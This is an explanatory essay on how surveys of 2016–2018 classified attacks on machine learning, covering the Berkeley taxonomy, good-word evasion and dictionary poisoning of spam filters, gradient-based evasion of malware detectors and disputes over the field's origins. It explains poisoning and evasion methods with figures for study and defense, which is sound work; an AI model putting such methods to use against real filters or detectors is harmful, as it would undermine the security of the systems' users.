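# How surveys of 2016–2018 reclassified attacks on machine learning

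## How attacks on learning systems were classified before 2016

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on computer systems that learn from data, and of defenses against those attacks. It grew out of computer security. By the early 2000s, spam filters and network intrusion detectors had begun to rely on statistical learning, which gave spammers and intruders a reason to study how such systems learn. Between 2016 and 2018, several groups of researchers surveyed the attacks published up to then and reclassified them. They could draw on a classification that a group at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed in 2006 and that other researchers extended over the following nine years.

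### A spam filter and two ways to beat it

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam and legitimate mail for a spam filter. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) describes two kinds of filter that can both be expressed as a list of word weights and a threshold. Roughly speaking, a word's weight is positive if the word is evidence of spam and negative if it is evidence of legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total passes the threshold.

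The weights are the filter's parameters. Training sets their values using examples already labeled with the right answers; Lowd and Meek used 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had marked as spam or legitimate. During inference, the trained filter classifies new mail. A false negative is spam that the filter lets through, and a false positive is legitimate mail that it blocks.

More generally, a learning algorithm picks a function $f$ from some family $F$ so as to make the fewest or cheapest mistakes on a training set $S$. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, write this as

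$$f^* = \arg\min_{f \in F} \sum_{(x_i, y_i) \in S} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

where $x_i$ is a training input, $y_i$ its correct label and $\ell$ a penalty for a wrong prediction. The formula is only useful if tomorrow's mail resembles the mail in $S$. This is the stationarity assumption, and an attacker can break it at either end.

Evasion means manipulating an input so that a trained model misclassifies it, as when a spammer writes "vi@gra" to get past a filter that has learned the usual spelling. Such an input is an adversarial example, although most people now associate that term with later work on deep neural networks. Poisoning means manipulating the training data so that the learned model makes errors.

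### The three axes

The Berkeley group sorted attacks along three axes. Influence is whether the attacker affects the training data, security violation is the kind of harm, and specificity is how narrowly the attacker chooses which inputs the system gets wrong. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) restated the scheme four years later in different wording.

| Axis | Option | Barreno and colleagues, 2006 | Barreno and colleagues, 2010 |
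|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | Causative | "alter the training process through influence over the training data" | "influence learning with control over training data" |
| Influence | Exploratory | "do not alter the training process" but probe the learner, or analyse it offline, to discover information | "exploit misclassifications but do not affect training" |
| Security violation | Integrity | "results in intrusion points being classified as normal" | "compromise assets via false negatives" |
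| Security violation | Availability | "so many classification errors, both false negatives and false positives", that the system becomes useless | "cause denial of service, usually via false positives" |
| Specificity | Targeted | focus on "a particular point or a small set of points" | "focus on a particular instance" |
| Specificity | Indiscriminate | "a very general class of points" | "encompass a wide class of instances" |

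The change in the definition of availability affects how some attacks are classified. Suppose an attacker trains a filter to let nearly all spam through, and the administrator switches it off. This is an availability attack under the 2006 wording, but it looks more like an integrity attack under the 2010 wording, because the damage comes from false negatives. The meaning of "exploratory" also changed, from finding out information about the learner to exploiting its mistakes.

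Each of the three axes has two options, and a choice on one doesn't restrict the others, so the scheme has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 classes. The 2010 article says "at least eight" because it treats every axis, especially specificity, as a spectrum. It illustrates all eight classes with spam examples.

| | Targeted | Indiscriminate |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, integrity | Mis-train the filter to pass one particular spam message | Mis-train it to pass any one of many variants |
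| Causative, availability | Mis-train the filter to block one legitimate message | Mis-train it to block ordinary mail in general |
| Exploratory, integrity | Disguise one chosen spam message | Try many spam messages and use whichever gets through |
| Exploratory, availability | Flood one person's inbox with replies to forged mail | Flood any of several inboxes |

The first row is the least obvious. A spammer who wants to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" can first send harmless mail that reads "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only counts single words cannot tell the two apart, so training on the harmless message as legitimate mail makes it more likely to let the spam through.

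The example in the last row is weak because it doesn't exploit anything the filter has learned. The attacker puts the victim's address in the "From" line of a spam campaign, and the victim's inbox fills with bounced mail and angry replies. Barreno and colleagues conceded that exploratory availability attacks on learning components were uncommon, and suspected that attackers without access to training had better ways to cause a denial of service. "Targeted" also has a different meaning in that row, where the attacker can single out a person but not a message, because the flood affects the whole inbox.

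The 2010 article went on to use the axes to set up a game. The defender moves first and chooses a learning procedure $H$. In an exploratory game the attacker then chooses a procedure $A_E$ that shapes the data on which the classifier will have to perform. In a causative game the attacker also chooses a procedure $A_T$ that shapes the training data $X$. Training yields $f = H(X)$, the attacker's procedure yields evaluation data $E$, and the players settle up according to the total cost

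$$\sum_{(x,y) \in E} C(x, f(x), y)$$

Influence therefore determines which moves are available to the attacker. The other two axes only shape the cost function $C$, which is high for false negatives in an integrity attack, for false positives in an availability attack, and for a few particular inputs in a targeted attack. The scheme thus combines one axis that describes the attacker's means with two that describe the attacker's goals, and later authors break up this combination.

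### Two attacks on spam filters

In a good-word attack, the spammer pads a message with words that the filter associates with legitimate mail. These words have negative weights, which pull the message's spam score below the filter's threshold. Lowd and Meek tested the attack on a naive Bayes filter, which treats words as independent of one another within each class, and on a maximum entropy filter, a form of logistic regression. They measured how many words a spammer had to add to get half of the currently blocked spam through.

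"Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters" describes a passive attacker, who can't test messages against the filter and has to guess which words to add to spam. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so much spam already contained random words. Adding common English words worked, but required hundreds or thousands of them. The most effective approach was to add words that are frequent in ordinary text and rare in spam. With the right source of ordinary text, 112 such words were enough to get spam past the naive Bayes filter and 149 to get it past the maximum entropy filter.

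The active attacker can send test messages and see whether they get through. The attacker starts with one message the filter passes and one it blocks, then changes words one at a time until two messages differ by a single word and fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The attacker then adds each dictionary word in turn to the barely blocked message, and a word counts as good if the message now gets through. With 3,000 to 4,300 queries on average, the attacker needed 59 words against naive Bayes and 20 against maximum entropy. A more thorough search for the strongest words took more than 60,000 queries and reduced these numbers to 29 and 9.

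On the three axes, this is an exploratory integrity attack. It is targeted if the spammer has one particular message to deliver and indiscriminate if the spammer will accept any message that works. Barreno and colleagues listed the paper under both.

The only effective remedy Lowd and Meek found was to retrain the filter often. Retraining is also what lets a poisoner in. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, showed this in 2008 with an attack on SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes gives each word $w$ a raw spam score

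$$P_S(w) = \frac{s(w)}{s(w) + h(w)}$$

where $s(w)$ is the share of the spam in the training set that contains the word, and $h(w)$ the share of the legitimate mail that does. The filter adjusts the scores of words it has seldom seen towards a default value, combines the most telling scores into one number between 0 and 1, and labels the message legitimate (up to 0.15), spam (above 0.9) or "unsure".

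In the dictionary attack, the attacker sends the victim messages that contain an entire dictionary. The filter trains on these messages as spam, so it counts every word in the dictionary as stronger evidence of spam. The attacker needs no control over labels and very little over message headers.

The attack raises the scores of rare words far more than those of common ones. In a training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, a word that occurs in two legitimate messages and no spam has a raw score of 0. After 101 attack messages, its score is about 0.98. A common word that occurs in 2,500 legitimate messages and 100 spam messages moves only from 0.04 to 0.07. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) explain that changing the scores of rare words is enough for the attack to work because, although any particular rare word is unlikely to appear in the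 next message, several rare words probably will.

Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on 10,000 training messages, half of them spam. One version used an English spelling dictionary of 98,568 words. Another used the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an old internet discussion system, and did more harm because it included slang and misspellings that people use. With 101 attack messages, about 1% of the training set, the Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail, enough that most users would be better off without the filter.

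The 1% figure makes the attack look somewhat more impressive than it was, as the paper acknowledged, because each attack message was enormous. At 204 messages, or 2% of the training set, the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, so a defender who checked message size could have noticed the attack.

The same paper also describes a targeted counterpart, the focused attack. The attacker knows something about one legitimate message that has yet to arrive, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, and fills the attack emails with words likely to occur in it. With 300 attack messages aimed at a 5,000-message inbox, guessing 30% of the target's words changed the filter's classification of 60% of targets. The test used only 20 targets, so the 60% figure is rough. Both attacks are causative availability attacks and differ only in specificity.

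(Lowd and Meek had already used the name "dictionary attack" for their failed experiment with random words. That was evasion, and it has nothing to do with poisoning SpamBayes.)

### What the three axes left out

The three-axis scheme has no axis for what an attacker knows about the system, so it puts Lowd and Meek's passive and active attackers in the same class. The passive attacker needs 149 words to get past the maximum entropy filter, while the active attacker needs 9. This difference is due entirely to what each was able to find out about the filter.

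In 2006 Barreno and colleagues followed standard security practice and assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm. They discussed probing, hidden features and secret training data at some length, and their first research question was how much it matters to keep information from an adversary. In the 2010 paper the attacker again knows the algorithm, and often some or all of the training set. How much the attacker can learn about the data and the trained classifier is "setting specific". Knowledge was thus part of the threat model, the statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do, but the classification gave the same label to two attacks that differed only in knowledge.

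There is a defensible reason for this. If in doubt, the 2010 authors preferred to overestimate the attacker, and a defender who assumes the worst has less need to grade attackers by what they know. The one attack that the 2006 paper analyses mathematically follows this policy. The target is a detector that draws a sphere of fixed radius around the mean of its training data, treats everything inside as normal, and retrains on whatever it has accepted. The attacker wants a point outside the sphere to pass, and keeps adding points at the edge nearest to it, so that the sphere creeps over. If $N$ honest points support the sphere at the start, moving its centre by $D$ radii takes at least

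$$N(e^{D} - 1)$$

attack points. A shift of three radii costs about 19 attack points for every honest one. The attacker in this derivation knows the algorithm, the features and the detector's current state, and controls all new data. A less informed attacker could hardly do better, so the bound is useful to a defender.

But it shows little about what a realistic attacker could achieve. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, a later paper on a popular family of classifiers, has the same limitation. It assumes that the attacker knows the training data. The paper describes this assumption as generally unrealistic and suggests that a real attacker could collect a surrogate training set from the same source.

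The scheme also has no category for theft of information, although the 2006 paper mentions that a classifier's decision boundary might leak confidential information about the training set. Nor does it distinguish attacks by which wrong answer the attacker wants, because the 2010 paper covers only classifiers with two classes, harmful and benign, where each input has only one possible wrong answer. It leaves classifiers with more classes for future work.

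### Additions from 2011 to 2015

Huang and colleagues, a group that overlapped with the original one, added privacy as a third security violation, which they noted the 2006 scheme had not captured. In a privacy violation, the adversary "obtains information from the learner" and so compromises the secrecy or privacy of the system's users. Either kind of influence can be used: the attacker may query a finished classifier to learn about its training data, or may plant training examples that make it reveal something about the others. If every combination is counted, the scheme now had twelve classes.

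Privacy fits poorly with integrity and availability, because attacks on those two cause classification errors, whereas a classifier can leak its training data without making any. The same paper also leaves the meaning of availability unclear. Its list of definitions uses the 2006 version, which covers both false positives and false negatives, but the explanation a few lines later mentions only false positives.

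In their 2011 paper, Huang and colleagues discussed the attacker's knowledge separately but still left it out of their taxonomy. They divided it into knowledge of the learning algorithm, of the feature space (the measurements the algorithm works with) and of the data. They illustrated degrees of knowledge of the data with an attacker who injects junk traffic into a backbone network to poison the training of a detector for denial-of-service attacks. An uninformed attacker adds junk at random. A locally informed attacker can see the traffic at one compromised entry point. A globally informed attacker sees every link and even future traffic, which is impossible in practice but shows the limit. By raising average traffic 10%, the locally informed attacker increased the share of later attacks that went undetected from 3.67% to 28%.

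They also distinguished two forms of control over data. An insertion model lets the attacker add a few data points with any content, as the author of a dictionary email does. An alteration model lets the attacker change any or all of the existing points, but only by a limited amount.

The most thorough revision was *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017), first published in a journal in April 2014. It replaced the flat list of axes with a model of the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. Security violation (now including privacy) and specificity became part of the goal, and influence became part of capability. Capability also covered whether the attack changes class proportions, how many samples of each class the attacker controls, and which features the attacker can alter and by how much.

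Knowledge finally had a place of its own. Earlier work had "only been qualitatively discussed" on this point, in the authors' judgement, and they proposed to specify it component by component:

- the training data
- the set of features
- the learning algorithm and the kind of decision function it produces
- the trained decision function with its actual parameters
- any feedback the classifier gives, such as its verdicts on test inputs

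This separates the two good-word attackers, because only the active one has feedback. Neither has the filter's training data or weights, and both have a fair idea that it works on words.

Unlike the axes, the model also let a designer simulate attacks before anyone deployed the classifier. Once the designer has written down the attacker's goal as a quantity to maximise, along with what the attacker knows and can change, the best attack is the solution to an optimisation problem. For an indiscriminate integrity attack, the quantity might be the fraction of malicious samples that the classifier accepts. Biggio and colleagues also reworded the old terms. They described an exploratory attack as one that exploits knowledge of the trained classifier to cause misclassifications, which is close to what most people now call evasion.

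*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, posted by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues in November 2015, classified attacks on deep neural networks differently, on a chart of the attacker's goals against the attacker's capabilities. The goals run from lowering the network's confidence in its answer, to causing any wrong answer, to causing one chosen wrong answer, to making one particular input come out as one particular wrong class. An image classifier may have ten classes or a thousand, so an attacker can choose among wrong answers, which is impossible with a two-class spam filter. The goal axis mostly measures how specific that choice is.

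That chart ranks capabilities mostly by how much the attacker knows. The strongest attacker knows both the network's architecture and its training data. Weaker attackers know only one of the two, or can only submit inputs and see the outputs. The weakest has a set of input–output pairs and cannot choose new inputs. No row covers tampering with the training data, so the dictionary attack cannot be classified on the chart.

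## The surveys, their scope, and the dispute over when the field began

In December 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues posted *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which showed that changing a photograph's pixels almost imperceptibly could make a deep neural network misclassify it. Such networks, which pass an input through many successive layers of simple functions, had recently become the leading tool for recognising images. The finding set off a rush of papers on attacks and defenses. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) counted more than 150 preprints in two years. Between late 2016 and late 2018 at least seven groups of researchers surveyed this literature, and they disagreed about how much of it was new.

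### Two broad surveys from security research

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) complained in *SoK* that researchers in machine learning, security, statistics and the theory of computation all worked on the security of learning systems without a common vocabulary. "SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", a label that security conferences use for papers that organise existing work. Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel worked at Pennsylvania State University, and Arunesh Sinha and Michael Wellman at the University of Michigan. They posted the paper in November 2016 and presented a revised version at the IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy in April 2018.

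The survey by Papernot and colleagues covers attacks on training and on finished models, including those that cause wrong answers and those that steal models or training data. It follows data from the sensor that collects it to the action taken on the model's output. Its defensive goals include fairness and the ability to explain a model's outputs. Papernot and colleagues left out AI's wider effects on the safety of society and trusted computing platforms for machine learning. They concentrated on classifiers for brevity, and cited representative works rather than trying to list them all.

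The published *SoK* by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues omits from its list of contributions a theorem about accuracy and robustness that appeared in the first version. It now claims to go beyond earlier surveys by covering adversarial examples and recent progress in differentially private learning, which puts a mathematical limit on how much a trained model can reveal about any one person's data.

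Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli, of the University of Cagliari and the company Pluribus One, posted *Wild Patterns* in December 2017 and published it in 2018. Both had helped write the 2014 model of the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and they use an extended version of it here. *Wild Patterns* covers evasion and poisoning of supervised classifiers (those that learn from labeled examples), from linear spam filters to deep networks, in computer vision and cybersecurity. It refers the reader to other papers for attacks on clustering and feature selection, and mentions attacks on privacy without much detail. It is also partly a history, because Biggio and Roli wanted to connect the older research with the work on deep networks and correct what they saw as misconceptions about both.

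### Surveys of deep learning

*Adversarial Examples*, posted in December 2017 by Yuan, He and two colleagues, all at the University of Florida, has a much narrower scope. It covers only integrity attacks made on deep networks after training, and defines integrity attacks as those that worsen a model's measured performance.

They justify each limit. They focus on deep networks because these perform best, and because examples that fool them have also proved effective against older kinds of model. They focus on attacks that reduce performance because performance is essential to a model, though they note that confidentiality and privacy have also drawn attention. They consider only attacks on trained models, assuming that attackers may know a model but can't modify it, which they call a common assumption for online machine-learning services. They describe poisoning as an interesting topic but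 leave it out for lack of space. Most of the survey is about image classification, because most of the published attacks were, but one section covers other applications, including face recognition, language processing and malware detection.

The assumption about online services fails when a service keeps learning from data that its users supply. A user can then change the model without any access to it, as the dictionary attack on SpamBayes had shown nine years earlier. The limit on space justifies a shorter survey, but it has no bearing on how dangerous poisoning is.

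Akhtar and Mian posted *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* in January 2018. They wrote it for readers outside their field and assumed only a basic knowledge of deep learning and image processing. The survey describes attacks roughly in order of publication, with a separate section on attacks under real-world conditions, such as 3D-printed objects that fool a classifier. Akhtar and Mian call it the first comprehensive survey of attacks on deep learning in computer vision, although Yuan and colleagues had posted a survey, mostly about images, a few weeks earlier.

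By the autumn of 2018, anyone writing another survey had to explain why it was needed. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, posted that October, Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues (2018) objected that Akhtar and Mian had covered only computer vision. The five authors, based in India, the United States and Singapore, did not limit their own survey to one application, and they included attacks on training. They wrote mainly about deep networks but also covered the older support vector machines, because so many real systems use them.

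In the same month Alexandru Serban and Erik Poll, of Radboud University in the Netherlands, posted *Adversarial Examples*, a survey restricted to object recognition. Joost Visser joined them as an author in a version of February 2019. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) chose object recognition because most papers are about it and its examples are easy to understand. They aimed to cover that area completely, and they discuss why adversarial examples exist, what they mean for security and safety, how to make them and how to defend against them. They intended the survey to serve as both a tutorial and a catalogue.

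Serban and colleagues also reviewed two competing surveys. *A Data Driven View*, which Liu and colleagues published in the journal IEEE Access in 2018, covers both training and testing and places adversarial examples within the Berkeley group's older scheme. Serban and colleagues valued that link but thought the survey sacrificed too much detail for breadth. They said it does not explicitly cover any black-box attacks, in which the attacker can't look inside the model, or attacks that use geometric transformations of an image. They faulted the other survey, by Akhtar and Mian, for neglecting the security side and omitting defenses with provable guarantees. The second complaint is wrong, at least for the text now available, because Akhtar and Mian discuss two such defenses by name.

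| Survey | Model types | Stages | Attacker's aims | Application areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | Any, with a focus on classifiers | Training and inference | Wrong outputs, loss of service, theft of models or data | No restriction |
| Biggio and Roli | Supervised classifiers, linear to deep | Training and inference | Wrong outputs and loss of service; privacy in outline | Computer vision, cybersecurity |
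| Yuan and colleagues | Deep networks | Inference | Worse performance | Mainly image classification |
| Akhtar and Mian | Deep networks | Inference | Wrong outputs | Computer vision |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Mainly deep networks; some support vector machines | Training and inference | Wrong outputs, information about the model or its data | No restriction |
| Serban and colleagues | Mainly deep networks | Inference | Wrong outputs | Object recognition |

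Yuan and colleagues name the SoK as the inspiration for their threat model. Chakraborty and colleagues reuse much of its account of where an attacker can reach a system, including the example of a car that has to recognise a stop sign. Agreement among these three papers is therefore weak evidence that a category is natural.

### 2004 or 2014

Biggio and Roli set out to correct the "primary misconception" that research on attacks against machine learning began in 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues presented their paper at a conference. They list eleven recent papers that they say implicitly accept this date.

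Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues described spam filtering as a game between a spammer and a naive Bayes filter, with costs on both sides. Lowd and Meek's attacks followed in 2005, and the Berkeley group's classification in 2006. Biggio and Roli also point to meetings and journals. In 2007 NIPS, a large machine-learning conference, held a workshop on learning in adversarial environments. The journal *Machine Learning* followed it with a special issue, which included the Berkeley group's 2010 article. Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, hosted a workshop on learning methods for computer security. AISec, an annual workshop on artificial intelligence and security, reached its tenth edition in 2017.

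A research community therefore existed well before 2014, but 2004 is not an obvious starting point either. Biggio and Roli themselves mention earlier work by Matsumoto and colleagues, who showed that fake fingerprints made of a plastic-like material could mislead fingerprint readers. Chakraborty and colleagues list a 1993 paper by Michael Kearns and Ming Li on learning when someone maliciously corrupts some of the training examples, an attack now called poisoning. Even the subtitle of *Wild Patterns*, "Ten Years After the Rise of Adversarial Machine Learning", suggests a date closer to 2007.

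By the end of 2013, Szegedy and colleagues could have learned from the older community that linear classifiers were easy to fool. It was less clear whether nonlinear classifiers, which include deep networks, were too.

### The PDF detector

In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov published a detector for malicious PDF files and tried to evade it. One classifier they tested was a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, which can separate malicious from harmless files along a curved boundary. Their most aggressive attack succeeded on only 0.025% of the malicious files.

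They admitted they had no rigorous explanation for this, but guessed that the features that really mattered were "hidden behind a complex nonlinear transformation which is mathematically hard to invert". According to Biggio and Roli, the idea that nonlinear classifiers might resist evasion better than linear ones was becoming popular at the time.

The guess was wrong. Šrndić and Laskov had used an attack that could evade linear classifiers but was too simple for nonlinear ones. And an attacker does not have to invert the transformation. It is enough to know which small change to the file lowers its score fastest, and calculus supplies that. For a support vector machine with this kernel, the score of a file with features $x$ is

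$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_i \rVert^2} + b$$

Here the $x_i$ are training files that the classifier has retained, $y_i$ is $+1$ for a malicious file and $-1$ for a harmless one, the weights $\alpha_i$ and the constant $\gamma$ are positive, and $b$ is a constant. A positive score means "malicious". The score falls fastest in the direction

$$-\nabla f(x) = 2\gamma \sum_i \alpha_i y_i\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_i \rVert^2} (x - x_i)$$

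In this sum, each malicious training file pushes $x$ away from itself and each harmless one pulls it closer, while very distant files have almost no effect. The attacker takes a small step in the resulting direction, recomputes the sum and repeats until the score turns negative, making only changes that leave the malicious code working.

Biggio, Roli and six other researchers, including Šrndić and Laskov, published this method in 2013 as *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, and used it to evade nonlinear support vector machines and neural networks. In a 2014 paper, Šrndić and Laskov used the attack to show that PDF detectors with nonlinear classifiers were vulnerable after all.

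Biggio and Roli tell this story as a warning about testing. If a classifier resists an attack that was not aimed at it, we learn almost nothing about how it would do against a targeted one. That seems right, and it applies equally to defenses for deep networks. But the story weakens their claim that the older community had "largely explored" these phenomena before anyone found them in deep networks. In 2013 two specialists in that community still thought a nonlinear classifier might be robust because of its nonlinearity. The paper that refuted them appeared the same year Szegedy and colleagues posted theirs.

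### Two discoveries in 2013

Biggio and Roli call the two papers a parallel discovery from different premises. Biggio and Roli had been trying to evade detectors in security tasks such as spam and malware detection. Szegedy and colleagues wanted to interpret what deep networks learn, so they looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its classification. They expected obvious changes to the background or the object, and were surprised that the changes were almost invisible. Ian Goodfellow, one of Szegedy's co-authors, has given the same explanation in a talk, and Biggio and Roli thank him for his comments on their timeline of the field.

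Whether this counts as one discovery or two depends on how much the size of the change matters. Yuan and colleagues credit the 2013 evasion paper with the first gradient-based attack on several kinds of classifier and the first such test on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They add that its method allowed more freedom to modify the data and that a person could easily spot the altered digits.

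Serban and colleagues reply that this makes no difference to security, because a machine doesn't distinguish small changes from large ones, so both do the same harm. They treat "adversarial classification", "evasion attack" and "adversarial example" as equivalent terms. Their argument is persuasive for a malware detector, where nobody looks at the input, but it misses what was surprising about the photographs. People already knew that a sufficiently altered message could get past a spam filter, but not that a highly accurate network could change its answer over a difference nobody can see. Serban and colleagues partly concede this when they criticise Liu and colleagues for not mentioning "the real intriguing property", which they say is that deep networks have very low robustness.

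### The claims of rediscovery

Biggio and Roli also argue that, after 2014, deep learning researchers independently rediscovered much of what the older community already knew. Their timeline shows the two bodies of research side by side, with dashed lines connecting related findings. Three of their claims are specific enough to check, at least against what the surveys report about the papers.

**Surrogate models.** An attacker who cannot see inside a model can train a surrogate to imitate it and prepare the attack on that. In *Practical black-box attacks against machine learning*, Papernot and colleagues attacked deep networks this way, and Biggio and Roli trace the idea to their own paper of 2013. The basic idea is certainly older than Papernot and colleagues' attack, since the 2012 paper on poisoning support vector machines had already suggested a surrogate training set. But in the black-box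 attack, the attacker also chooses inputs, sends them to the target, and uses the answers to refine the surrogate. Biggio and Roli acknowledge this refinement in their discussion of black-box attacks. Lowd and Meek's active spammer had queried a filter too, but did not train a copy of it. Biggio and Roli's claim therefore holds for the idea of a surrogate but not for the whole procedure.

Surrogates are useful because adversarial examples made against one model often fool another, a property called transfer. In one passage, Biggio and Roli say that their 2013 paper was the first to show transfer "between learning algorithms", and that the black-box paper later showed it for deep networks. In another, they say more narrowly that the 2013 experiment trained the same algorithm on different data. The narrower description is the safer basis for a claim of priority. The first passage also omits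 an earlier result for deep networks. Akhtar and Mian report that, before the black-box paper, Szegedy and colleagues had observed that a perturbation computed for one network could fool several others. Both groups therefore had some evidence of transfer in 2013, and it is hard to call either result a rediscovery of the other.

In an iterative projected gradient attack, the attacker takes a small step along the gradient, moves the input back to the nearest permitted point if it has changed too much, and repeats. Biggio and Roli say that Aleksander Madry and colleagues rediscovered this attack, and cite three papers as earlier uses of it on other classifiers. Two of these, from 2013 and 2014, are clearly earlier. The third, about the vision system of a robot called iCub, went online in August 2017, two months after the paper by Madry and colleagues. It is earlier only by date of formal publication,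 which Biggio and Roli use in their timeline.

"Rediscovered" is an odd word for this method. Akhtar and Mian report that Madry and colleagues recognised an existing attack on deep networks as a form of projected gradient descent, a standard optimisation technique, so they probably did not think they had invented it. Their main contribution was to train networks against the attack.

The timeline also links Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's attacks on defended networks to the older practice of maximizing the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer. Biggio and Roli call the two "similar", a weaker claim that is easier to accept.

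In each of these cases, the most important earlier paper is the one Biggio and Roli co-wrote in 2013, so they are judging their own priority. They have less at stake in the 2004 date, since the credit for that work goes to Dalvi and colleagues and to Lowd and Meek. The word "independently" is also doubtful in places. Papernot and McDaniel wrote five of the eleven papers that Biggio and Roli say accept the wrong start date, yet by November 2016 these two researchers were building on older threat models in the SoK. The SoK is not among the 125 references in *Wild Patterns*, which was posted a year later.

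### How much the other surveys credit

The SoK gives no history of the field, but Papernot and colleagues say they build on earlier threat models, and they keep the word "exploratory" for attacks at inference time.

Yuan and colleagues are more explicit, giving the older research its own subsection, which starts with Dalvi and colleagues and summarises the three axes and Biggio's work. They say that researchers have discussed adversarial examples against conventional models for decades, a slight exaggeration given that their history starts in 2004. Their reservations are that the Berkeley group dealt mainly with two-class problems and that the older attacks required knowledge of how a system extracts features from its raw input.

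Akhtar and Mian begin with Szegedy and colleagues, whom they credit with discovering a weakness of deep networks in image classification. The claim is accurate as worded, but they wrote for outsiders, who would not learn from the introduction that anyone had attacked a spam filter. The sequel by Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, still dates the discovery to 2013 and calls the 2018 survey the first peer-reviewed one on the topic. The second claim is plausible only if the topic is deep learning in computer vision, because the Berkeley group had reviewed attacks on learning systems in a journal in 2010.

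Chakraborty and colleagues give the least consistent account. In their introduction, they credit Szegedy and colleagues with discovering that deep networks are vulnerable, but in their conclusion they broaden this to "machine learning algorithms". The broader claim conflicts with their reference list, which includes earlier work by Dalvi and colleagues and both of the Berkeley group's articles. They also describe those two articles as surveys of particular applications, although the Berkeley scheme was general.

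Serban and colleagues firmly date the field to 2004. They complain that recent papers on deep networks leave out the earlier research and so lose important perspectives, and they consider the Berkeley scheme broad enough to include adversarial examples. However, they cite *Wild Patterns* for the early history, so they are not independent support for the 2004 date. Their own survey covers only the literature that followed Szegedy and colleagues.

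## When and where the attack happens: training, inference and the data pipeline

On the Berkeley group's influence axis, an attack is causative if it affects the training data and exploratory if it does not. Papernot and colleagues recast this as a division between attacks during training and attacks during inference, once the model's parameters are fixed. They also asked where the attacker intervenes between an event in the outside world and the system's response to it, a question missing from the three-axis scheme.

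### From the stop sign to the brakes

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can try to interfere with it. Papernot and colleagues lay these points out along a data pipeline. A sensor or database supplies an input, software converts it into features, the model computes an output from the features, and a person or another system acts on the output.

| Point in the pipeline | Traffic-sign recognition | Network intrusion detection |
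|---|---|---|
| Object or event | Traffic sign | Hostile network traffic |
| Sensor | Camera | Packet sniffer on a network card |
| Digital representation | JPEG image | Recorded packets |
| Features | Array of pixel values between 0 and 1 | Packet headers and data about traffic flows |
| Model output | Probability of each kind of sign | Probability of an attack |
| Action | The car brakes | The system shuts down infrastructure or filters traffic from the source |

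An attacker who wants a self-driving car to drive past a stop sign could put stickers on the sign, alter the image file, replace the model, or block the signal to the brakes. The three-axis scheme classifies the first two alike, as exploratory integrity attacks. Barreno and colleagues said in 2006 that they would not discuss how a system turns network events into data points. That omission supports Papernot and colleagues' claim that earlier threat models considered learning algorithms in isolation.

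The published attacks cover the pipeline unevenly. Papernot and colleagues mention that an attacker could tamper with the outputs, but none of the attacks they describe does this, perhaps because output tampering, such as blocking a signal to the brakes, takes no knowledge of machine learning.

### Four kinds of access to training

Papernot and colleagues rank attackers on the training phase by their access, from weakest to strongest:

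- reading some or all of the training data, or a summary of it
- injecting new examples into the training set
- modifying examples that are already there
- corrupting the learning logic, which means tampering with the learning algorithm itself

An attacker at the top of this ranking controls the model and is very hard to defend against. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards for its actions, the attacker may also modify the program's learning environment.

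The dictionary attack on SpamBayes is an example of injection. As an example of modification, Papernot and colleagues cite an experiment in which Battista Biggio and colleagues changed only the labels of training examples. Flipping about 40% of the labels at random was enough to degrade a support vector machine, and choosing which labels to flip reduced this to about 30%. The dictionary attack's messages needed to make up only about 1% of the training messages, though each was enormous. The two systems are too different for an exact comparison, but the ranking clearly orders attacks by the access they require rather than the damage they do.

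A theorem from Michael Kearns and Ming Li's 1993 paper limits what any learner can achieve against such attackers. Suppose the attacker can modify each training example with probability $\beta$, which for a large dataset amounts to modifying a share $\beta$ of it. As Papernot and colleagues report the result, no learning algorithm can achieve an error rate of $\varepsilon$ unless

$$\beta \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

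A learner can reach 90% accuracy ($\varepsilon = 0.1$) only if the attacker controls no more than 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, of the data. Staying below this limit does not make a particular learner safe, as SpamBayes showed.

Papernot and colleagues say they organise their discussion of training attacks around these capabilities, but they discuss only changes to labels and inputs. They give no example of an attack that uses the strongest of them, corrupting the learning logic.

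### Changing the features or changing the object

Papernot and colleagues also separate direct from indirect manipulation, in both training and inference. A direct attacker sets the feature values that reach the model, while an indirect attacker can only change something earlier in the pipeline, and that change has to survive the processing that follows.

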